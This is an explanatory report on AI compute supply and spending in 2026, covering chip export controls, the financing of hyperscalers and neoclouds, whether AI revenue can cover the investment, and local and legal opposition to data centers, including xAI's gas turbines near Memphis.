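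Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, can't yet fill the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected it to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is its tightest limit for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand. By then, however, Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, so Huawei would produce only about a ninth as much even if it smuggled in enough memory to match Nvidia's supply.

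Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows the effect on a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated each building's power from satellite images, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

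Colossus 2 has grown since, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Another Horinger building, due to start up in late December, would bring the share back to 7%. Horinger also needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity, which matters less in a country with spare electricity.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger campus than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. The developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). If the data center had a full gigawatt of IT power and matched the Ulanqab campus in efficiency, it would hold about 560,000 H100-equivalents, less than 40% of Colossus 2's total.

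Americans disagree about whether to sell China more chips. Supporters argue that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow the growth of local rivals. But Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). In the near term, Chinese companies would therefore mostly buy American chips in addition to Huawei's, not instead of them. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

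Blocking chip sales to China does little to reduce the world's total supply, because TSMC can use the same capacity for other customers. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved production to Rubin chips for American companies. The controls thus slow AI in China and may slightly speed it up in the United States.

### Taiwan and the war in Iran

American developers also face a political risk, because TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC's first Arizona fab is producing chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment, but those will take years.

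A blockade or war that stopped Taiwanese production would halt growth in the world's AI compute almost immediately, though existing data centers would keep running. If that compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave developers with 38% of what they would otherwise have had.

The war in Iran, which began in February 2026, threatened Taiwan's chip factories less directly. Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas, and tankers from Qatar have to pass Iran to leave the Persian Gulf. *CoWoS packaging & HBM supply remain primary production bottlenecks*, an online digest for AMD investors, lists a crisis in Middle Eastern gas and power among the risks mentioned on a TSMC earnings call. The war may have raised costs, but Broadcom's TPU shipments, which depend on TSMC, still doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. Any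 damage to chip production by then was probably small compared with the effects of the shortage of memory factories and packaging lines.

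## Whether the spending can pay for itself

A chip shortage benefits chip sellers, but buyers still have to earn back what they spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Microsoft recently lowered its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

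Goldman Sachs expects the largest cloud companies to spend about $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. Mills reports a broader Goldman estimate of $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031 for computing, data centers and power. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, or about 4% of American GDP, though some of it will be spent abroad. If the cloud companies alone held their spending at the 2028 level through 2031, they would account for the whole $7.6 trillion, so even this forecast seems to assume that growth nearly stops after 2028.

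### Debt and delay

Goldman projects that hyperscalers will issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, to fund about 35% of their capital expenditure. Hyperscalers account for only 40% of the AI industry's borrowing, and much of the rest goes to smaller companies with less income to fall back on.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined this borrowing in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the year's borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from under 6% in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

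Seven of these companies have about $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't count as debt on their balance sheets, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the seven companies' recorded debt at a little over $800 billion in mid-2026. The commitments include leases, purchase contracts and guarantees. A company that has signed a 15-year lease must pay the rent whether or not customers turn up, much as it would have to repay a loan. But some guarantees will never come due, so $3 trillion overstates what the companies will pay.

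Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the life of AI hardware at four to six years. This short lifespan makes companies reluctant to sign long leases. Some sign short ones instead and promise to compensate the owner if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when they leave. Meta gave a $28 billion guarantee of this kind and recorded no liability for it.

Borrowing makes construction delays more expensive. If a 1-gigawatt site costs $38 billion and opens six months late, its owner loses six months of the chips' useful life. An owner that paid out of profits otherwise loses only the return it could have earned on the money. An owner that borrowed 80% of the cost at 10% also owes about $1.5 billion in interest for those six months, or $2.3 billion at 15%, before any customer has paid. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, were yielding more than 15%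 in October 2026. If the borrower can't pay the interest from other income, it has to raise more money from investors who can see that the project is late.

Goldman's report also points out that delay gives demand time to catch up with spending. That helps an industry that is building too much, but not a company whose loan falls due in the meantime.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

CoreWeave and similar companies, known as neoclouds, often buy chips with help from Nvidia, which sells them. By July 2026 Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which draws on The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Nvidia agreed to pay some landlords if their tenants default, and promised to buy computing capacity itself. It also invested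 or agreed to invest more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a new cloud company, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia gets its $10 billion back as revenue, reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion, and owns a stake that it values at $10 billion. The investment was a good one if the cloud company finds enough customers. If the company fails, Nvidia has given away chips that cost $2.5 billion to make, and the sale it reported never reflected demand from outside the arrangement.

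Guarantees support chip sales less directly. Nvidia pays only if a tenant fails, but its promise to pay leads lenders to charge less, so the tenant can afford more chips. The danger is that a slump could cause many tenants to fail at once while also hurting Nvidia's sales. Nvidia has also committed to buying $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

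The same filing gives a rough limit on how much these arrangements could be inflating demand. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center sales in the quarter to October 2026, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other customers, including neoclouds. Sales to the other customers had nearly tripled in a year and made up more than half of the growth, but sales to hyperscalers also rose by about 70%. Demand would therefore still have grown quickly without Nvidia's financing, though by less than the overall 110%.

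Hyperscalers are also partly involved in circular financing. They invest in AI developers that rent computers from them, and those developers pay partly with investors' money. Nvidia has changed its plans for supporting OpenAI several times. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) describes a September 2025 letter of intent for up to $100 billion, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called "never a commitment". By July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly offering a $250 billion guarantee so that OpenAI could lease a data center.

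This support may be shrinking. In November, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, promised to be "disciplined and selective" with it, according to *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026). Months earlier, she had reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose borrowers and valued its guarantees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating the company's accounting, but the focus of the investigation is unclear, and its existence is not evidence of wrongdoing.

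### The break-even test

David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, devised the best-known test of whether AI spending can pay for itself. In *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024, he started with Nvidia's annual rate of data center sales. He doubled that figure because he assumed that chips are half the cost of a data center, with buildings, energy and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubled it again to allow a 50% margin for the businesses that use the computers.

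NVIDIA's results for the quarter to October 2026 give the following:

- Chips: $107.6 billion × 4 quarters = $430 billion a year
- Whole data centers: $430 billion × 2 = $861 billion
- Revenue needed from users: $861 billion × 2 = $1.72 trillion

Cahn's own results were $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026.

*AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) explains that each of these figures is the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life. People often mistake them for amounts the industry must earn every year, as Dubach does with the $600 billion in *AI Capex Arms Race*. If the equipment lasts five years, $1.72 trillion comes to $344 billion a year. It would be $430 billion a year over four years and $287 billion over six.

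The annual reading becomes correct if spending stays at this level for five years. Five years' worth of purchases would then be in use at once, and each year's purchases would need $344 billion in annual revenue, for a total of $1.72 trillion a year. The requirement is smaller for now because most of that equipment is yet to come. Cahn estimates that everything bought since ChatGPT appeared needs to bring in about $3 trillion over its lifetime, or $600 billion a year for five years.

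The result also depends heavily on his other assumptions.

| Assumption | Lifetime revenue needed from one year's purchases |
|---|---|
| Cahn's rule | $1.72 trillion |
| Chips and other IT equipment are 68% of the cost, not half | $1.26 trillion |
| Users' margin is 25%, not 50% | $1.15 trillion |
| Users' margin is 70% | $2.87 trillion |
| Investors also need a 10% annual return over five years | $2.27 trillion |

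The 68% comes from a Brookings estimate, reported in IEEE Techblog's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*, that a typical 200-megawatt campus would cost $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for IT equipment. Epoch AI's figures for a gigawatt site imply the same share. This suggests that Cahn's first doubling is too large. However, Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Cahn expects his rule to undercount increasingly because of those chips and rising memory prices. His cross-check avoids the problem by doubling the hyperscalers' capital expenditure instead. That spending is about $750 billion in 2026, so the result is also $1.5 trillion.

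Margins are harder to predict because they depend on competition. AT&T raised the share of its AI work done by open models, which anyone can download, from 20% in May 2026 to 40% in September, and reported savings of up to 80%. If many customers did the same, AI use could grow greatly while developers earned less from each customer.

A chip's useful life also depends on the market. Cahn warned in 2024 that Nvidia's H100s would soon lose their value as better chips arrived. But by 2026, a shortage had raised the price of renting an H100. Chips bought in 2023 have held their value better than he feared, though that could change quickly if supply caught up with demand.

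### What AI companies earn

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of any other large AI developer. Its annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in about $17 billion, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion. Neither had reached the $100 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast for one company by mid-2026.

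Together the two developers were earning about $108 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $600 billion that Cahn's rule requires for the equipment bought so far. This leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller companies earn from AI, which is hard to separate from their other income. Better AI may help Meta sell more advertising, for instance, but Meta doesn't bill advertisers separately for it. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in cloud sales at both companies in October, though some of that growth is rent paid by AI developers.

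According to IEEE Techblog, Callum Williams of the *Economist* compared several independent estimates, which suggest that the hyperscalers need $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030. That is five to six times what they earn now on a generous count. It implies current revenue of about $500 billion, which would have to rise by 50% to 57% a year to grow five- or sixfold in four years. Anthropic has been growing far faster than that, but few businesses have sustained growth of 50% a year or more once they were earning hundreds of billions of dollars.

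OpenAI's revenue growth has already slowed. Its revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third. But at the end of November its annualized revenue was around $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). It has also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November.

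These figures are less exact than they look. An annual rate, or run rate, is the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day scaled up to a year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish full accounts, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

The slowdown reflects OpenAI's own problems more than weak demand for AI. Early users disliked its November model, GPT-6.2. 虎嗅网 reports that, in one measure of developers' use, OpenAI's share of spending was 23.9% after the release of GPT-6 in September and has since fallen to 5.9%. Some of those customers presumably went to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI still has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could cover about three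 years of losses at the current rate, which makes the forecasts of bankruptcy in 2027 look premature.

The companies building data centers for OpenAI, however, have a large stake in which developer wins. A landlord can look for another tenant, and Anthropic already rents space at Colossus 2, a site built by a competitor. But a new tenant would know the landlord was desperate and could ask for a lower rent.

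Investors have been more enthusiastic about Anthropic. It sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, and raised about $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for just over two gigawatts of data centers. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in *Fortune*, but by December 4 they were 45% above it. The sale's success doesn't mean the spending will pay off, since shareholders who pay 22 times revenue are relying on many more years of growth.

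The hyperscalers can wait longer for the spending to pay off because their older businesses are so profitable. Even so, the credit rating agency S&P expects all of them to spend more cash than they take in during 2026 and 2027, with no improvement until 2028 or 2029, according to IEEE Techblog.

### Covello's trillion-dollar question

Jim Covello, then head of global stock research at Goldman Sachs, was among the first prominent skeptics on Wall Street. In the bank's June 2024 report *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, he asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He thought AI would have to handle complex tasks to justify an expected $1 trillion of spending, and doubted that it was built to do so. He also argued that successful technologies such as the internet were cheaper from the start than what they replaced, whereas AI was an expensive way to replace low-paid work.

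The spending that worried him was expected to total a trillion dollars over several years. Goldman itself now expects the cloud companies to spend more than that in 2027 alone. But revenue has risen too. When he wrote, OpenAI was earning $3.4 billion a year, about a fifteenth of its current rate, and most other AI companies earned very little. Cahn, who had his own doubts around the same time, says AI coding has given developers a clearer way to make money.

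Programming is also well-paid work, so Covello's point about cheap labor no longer fits AI's most profitable use. His broader doubt has held up better. Few executives surveyed in 2026 had seen any effect on productivity at their firms, and customers won't keep spending more forever on tools that don't save them money.

### Railways and telecoms

A bubble forms when investors pay more for an asset than its future income can justify, often because they expect to resell it at a higher price. The technology behind it can still succeed, which is why both sides cite the British railways of the 1840s and the American telecom companies of the late 1990s.

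Aschenbrenner used these examples in *Situational Awareness* to show that spending on this scale is possible. By his figures, private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's GDP. That averages 4% a year, close to what Goldman's $7.6 trillion would be as a share of the American economy. American telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. According to the Federal Reserve's report, data center investment may soon outpace the telecom investment of those years.

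Critics point to the investors' losses. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Promoters never built many of the lines Parliament had approved, and some of the lines they did build competed for the same passengers. The railways carried people and freight for generations, but many of the original shareholders sold at a loss.

The telecom bust has more in common with AI spending. Companies laid fiber-optic cable across the United States because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also found ways to send much more data through each fiber, which added to the surplus. Equipment makers such as Lucent had lent money to their customers and lost much of it when those customers failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, filed for bankruptcy in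 2002.

Each of these mistakes has a possible equivalent today. AI developers might overestimate future use, more efficient models might need fewer chips, and Nvidia might have to honor its guarantees. But demand for AI chips in 2026 exceeds supply, whereas much of the new fiber carried no traffic. The largest builders are also far richer than the telecom companies were. The Federal Reserve says the hyperscalers' cash flow has limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026, though this advantage is shrinking.

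Cahn accepts the comparison with railways but thinks AI investors are in a worse position. The owner of the only track between two cities can charge high fares, while one company's computing time is much like another's. When a business has high fixed costs and low running costs, competitors tend to cut prices until they barely cover the running costs, as airlines often do. This hasn't happened during the chip shortage, but it could soon after the shortage ends, especially if indebted owners accept any rent that helps them pay their interest.

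Share prices show that investors are nervous. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell by more than 4.5% soon after Anthropic's flotation, and that Nvidia's shares had lost 40% in a month. Nvidia's fall was partly due to Huang's resignation that month (the board soon reinstated him) and the newly reported accounting investigation. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell another 8% and CoreWeave 12%. Falls like these can slow construction, because a neocloud whose shares and bonds are losing value must pay more to finance its next data center.

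### What would survive a crash

After the telecom bust, new owners bought cable cheaply, and it was still in the ground when video and online services needed it. AI chips age much faster than cable. In the Brookings estimate, buildings and power equipment make up $2.6 billion of a campus's $8.2 billion cost, or about 32%. If the same share applied to Goldman's $7.6 trillion, around $2.4 trillion would go into buildings and power equipment that can last for decades, and the rest would need replacing within four to six years.

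The long-lived part could be valuable. Grid connections take so long to get that a finished site with one would attract buyers even if the computers inside were worthless. A gigawatt campus in the desert would have fewer other potential users, though. London Business School's *AI infrastructure* reports that investors prefer major cities, where other tenants could use a data center if AI demand fell short.

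The chips would also keep running for a while. Suppose a site cost $38 billion to build, and a year later its bankrupt owner sold it for a fifth of that. Over the remaining four years, the new owner would spend $1.9 billion a year on the purchase and about $0.5 billion a year on electricity. The original owner's costs were roughly $8.1 billion a year. The new owner could therefore charge 70% less and still break even, so people who use AI might benefit from a crash. Cahn expects the harm to fall mainly on investors, while new companies gain from cheap computing.

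That may be too optimistic about who the investors are. EconoTimes reports that the largest American banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities involved in this financing. Not all of that depends on AI, and most of it would survive the failure of a few neoclouds. But savers who have never bought a technology share could still lose money through their banks and pension funds.

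Cheap computing would also be temporary. Fiber could sit unused for ten years until customers arrived, but chips sold off in a crash in 2027 would mostly be obsolete by about 2032. The supply of computing would then shrink unless users were paying enough to cover the full cost of new chips.

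## Legal limits and local opposition

Government bodies, as well as lenders, can hold up a data center that has chips and customers waiting. In the United States, town councils, state agencies and utility regulators each control part of the permission a developer needs to build and run one, and many of them answer to voters who live near the site or pay into the same electricity system.

### The approvals a data center needs

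The details differ between states, but a large project usually depends on five decisions.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How it can stop or delay a project |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county council, after advice from a planning board | The council can refuse to rezone the land or ban large data centers, and in some places voters can overturn its approval |
| Air permit | State environmental agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | A major source of pollution needs one before construction, and opponents can appeal |
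| Water | Local water utility, or a state agency for wells and rivers | Either can refuse a supply or limit the amount |
| Utility contract | The electricity utility, often with a state regulator's approval | The utility sets the connection date, deposits and minimum payments |
| Electricity rates | State utility commission, or the governing board of a public utility | It decides which customers pay for new lines and power plants |

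A council has wide discretion over rezoning, but an environmental agency generally must grant a permit if the application meets the legal standard. Opponents therefore have their best chance of stopping a project at the zoning stage. Later challenges more often end in delay or extra conditions.

A developer can avoid some of these decisions, but doing so often makes another one harder. On-site gas turbines make the developer less dependent on the utility, but they also make the air permit far more important. Leasing federal land, as Anthropic proposed, would avoid local zoning, but the Clean Air Act would still apply.

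### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Arshad, and its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the overall vote against data centers at 77%. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters complained about energy bills, land use and a lack of local control.

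Ten of the places were cities and villages in Ohio that amended their charters to restrict the largest data centers. A charter is a town's basic law, so a later council can't undo the change with an ordinary vote. Ruddock (2026) explains in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that some Ohio towns were rejecting an existing project, while others acted in advance because of what had happened to their neighbors.

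These towns are not a random sample of the country. Citizens proposed more than half of the measures, presumably where opposition was already strong. A survey that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a better idea of national opinion. It found that 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area, though some of them may accept data centers elsewhere.

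State elections could matter more than the local measures. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data center construction, and the governor-elect of Texas urged the outgoing governor to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the elected commission that sets electricity rates, for the first time since 1996. In July, New York had already become the first state to pause new hyperscale data centers, through an executive order, according to Inside Climate News. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also worried about grocery and gas prices.

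The industry tried to prevent this. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led a network of groups that spent millions of dollars on the elections. Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little.

### Capacity at risk and capacity lost

Most of the large numbers in circulation measure planned capacity at risk, meaning capacity that a new law or a hostile official might block. That capacity is lost only if the developer gives up and nobody builds a substitute elsewhere.

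The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that the elections put 191 GW of planned data centers at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). At 70% of capacity, those data centers would use more than a quarter of the electricity the US now generates. But developers were never going to build most of them within a few years. Many of the plans probably resemble the speculative requests that fill the waiting lists for grid connections, and banning a project that has no land, customer or power does not reduce how much gets built.

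In an October report described by Mills, Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that had been canceled or significantly delayed since January and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. If the 76 averaged 200 MW, the size of the typical campus in the Brookings estimate, they would total about 15 GW. SemiAnalysis expects all new American data centers to need 21 GW in 2026, so local opposition may already affect a meaningful share of construction.

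But the figure combines delays with cancellations, and a canceled project can reappear under another company, as OpenAI's Abilene expansion did under Microsoft. A developer rejected by one town can apply to another, or may have already applied to both. On these assumptions, the capacity permanently lost is therefore less than 15 GW, perhaps much less, though moving still delays the developer.

### Who pays for the grid

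Higher electricity bills are among the most common complaints, and researchers disagree about how much data centers are to blame. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids in a 2026 paper in *Nature Energy*, which Arshad summarizes. They estimated how much data centers had raised wholesale prices in different areas, and compared the cost of the infrastructure tied to data centers' growth with the amount the data centers paid.

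Price effects varied widely by location. In 2025 data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so if suppliers passed on the whole increase, a Bay Area household would pay 6% to 10% more. Lower-income and rural households bore the heaviest burden.

Data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion infrastructure cost, or 38%, and left $5.13 billion to everyone else. The five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, so covering the whole shortfall would have added about 1% to their spending. Charging data centers the full cost might therefore remove a major grievance without making many projects unprofitable.

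An earlier study of Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, was more favorable to the industry. The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that existing rates assigned costs fairly to the customers who caused them. It also warned that growing demand would probably raise everyone's costs. JLARC's findings do not necessarily conflict with the later ones, because it examined a single state before the largest recent additions, and regulators and economists can divide costs among customers differently. Residential electricity prices in Virginia have since risen by more than 13% in a year, according to Fortune (2026).

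Data centers are only one reason electricity prices are rising. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review published by Columbia University's energy policy center, also lists storm damage, fuel prices, regulation and work to strengthen the grid. The consultancy Bates White makes a similar point in *Leveraging Large Loads to Improve the US Electricity System* (2026), and notes that 77% of American coal capacity is over 40 years old. Utilities would have to replace many of those plants even without new data centers.

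The industry's best reply is that a large new customer can lower the cost per unit of electricity for everyone, because a utility has to pay for its lines and power plants however much it sells. In an invented example, a utility starts with fixed costs of $10 billion a year, and data centers are expected to raise its sales by a fifth.

| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold | Fixed cost per MWh |
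|---|---|---|---|
| No data centers | $10 billion | 100 TWh | $100 |
| Data centers use spare capacity | $10 billion | 120 TWh | $83 |
| The utility expands and data centers arrive | $13 billion | 120 TWh | $108 |
| The utility expands and they don't arrive | $13 billion | 100 TWh | $130 |

Other customers gain in the second row, lose a little in the third and lose a lot in the fourth. The industry's argument was strong while the grid had spare capacity, but it weakens as that capacity runs out. A specialist interviewed by Fortune pointed to the fourth case as one way data centers could raise prices in future, even if they had not in the past.

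### Special tariffs and "bring your own power"

Regulators have started to write separate rates for data centers, known as large-load tariffs, mainly to prevent the fourth case. Ohio's utility commission approved an early one for AEP Ohio in July 2025. Under this tariff, a new data center above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power it says it needs, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Developers serious about a site can accept such terms, so the tariff probably discouraged mostly speculative requests.

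If the data centers in the invented example arrived, they would owe about $2.2 billion a year of the $13 billion. Under a rule like Ohio's, they would owe 85% of that, or $1.8 billion, even if they never used power. Other customers would then pay about $112 per megawatt-hour instead of $130.

Some states go further and make data centers supply their own electricity. Delaware was the first to do so, in August 2026, according to Arshad. The industry calls this "bring your own power", and many developers were already doing it to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The practice keeps the cost of new power plants off household bills, but if the power comes from gas turbines, people nearby may breathe dirtier air.

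### Taxes and jobs

Developers also point to the taxes that data centers pay. JLARC found that these taxes supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in one Virginia county with a mature industry. A data center can be unusually profitable for a county government because its equipment is worth a great deal and its staff send few children to local schools.

Data center jobs are mostly temporary. JLARC estimates that a typical Virginia data center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and around 50 once it is running. A town that hosts a single project soon has few of these jobs left, though a series of projects may provide years of building work.

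State tax breaks reduce the public's gain. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Ruddock cites, and the state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end it. The county that hosts a data center keeps the property taxes, while higher electricity prices can affect a whole region, so a county may sensibly approve a project that its neighbors have good reason to oppose.

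### xAI's turbines in the Memphis area

Colossus 2, the largest AI data center now running, shows how far a developer can get before legal limits are enforced. The computers are in Memphis, Tennessee, but the gas turbines that power them are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the company brought in portable turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity on its schedule.

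The company, then called xAI, avoided the wait for an air permit as well. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told it the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. xAI began with 18 turbines that August. It had 46 by May 2026, and the regulator said the company did not have to report new ones, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported 59, based on the regulator's emails. Gaffney reports 69 for the same month, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW, comparable to that of the largest power plants in the state.

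Gaffney also describes resident Taylor Logsdon, whose children say the noise keeps them awake. A $7 million sound wall has done little to help. Other residents have sued over the noise, which they say has made them lose sleep and lowered the value of their homes, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

xAI did apply for a permit for 41 permanent turbines. By its own figures, they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to object, but the state's permit board approved the turbines unanimously in March, as Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* recounts. Civil rights and community groups appealed in April, according to the Southern Environmental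 Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

In the main lawsuit, filed that same month, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over 27 of the temporary turbines, which have a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. It says they could emit 1,700 tons of smog-causing nitrogen oxides a year. In May it also asked the court to order the turbines stopped while the case continued, as Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* describes.

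The federal government sided with xAI in June. The Justice Department argued that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, and a Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, still seeking the power to end the case.

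On October 30 Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). This fits the federal definition of a stationary turbine, quoted by DeSoto County News, which covers any turbine that isn't meant to propel itself while it works and so plainly includes one on a parked trailer. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't settle whether xAI broke the law or what it would owe. If the court has to set a penalty, the company's reliance on the regulator's advice may count in its favor.

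Stan reports that the NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation and each had run for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 495 MW would bring in $5 billion to $6 billion a year, so the maximum penalty would be less than a quarter of the revenue. A company in that position has little financial reason to wait for a permit, and an order to switch off the turbines would be a much greater threat to it than a fine.

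Colossus 2 has kept growing since the NAACP sued, though the legal process has added cost and uncertainty. Mississippi has set dates for retiring the temporary turbines, but Our Tupelo reports that some may stay beyond the original one-year limit.

### Lawsuits against moratoria

Developers and landowners can also challenge data center moratoria in court. Lawsuits already claim that the moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in the Faster, Please! newsletter. The US Constitution requires governments to compensate owners when taking private property, and a ban on building can count as a taking.

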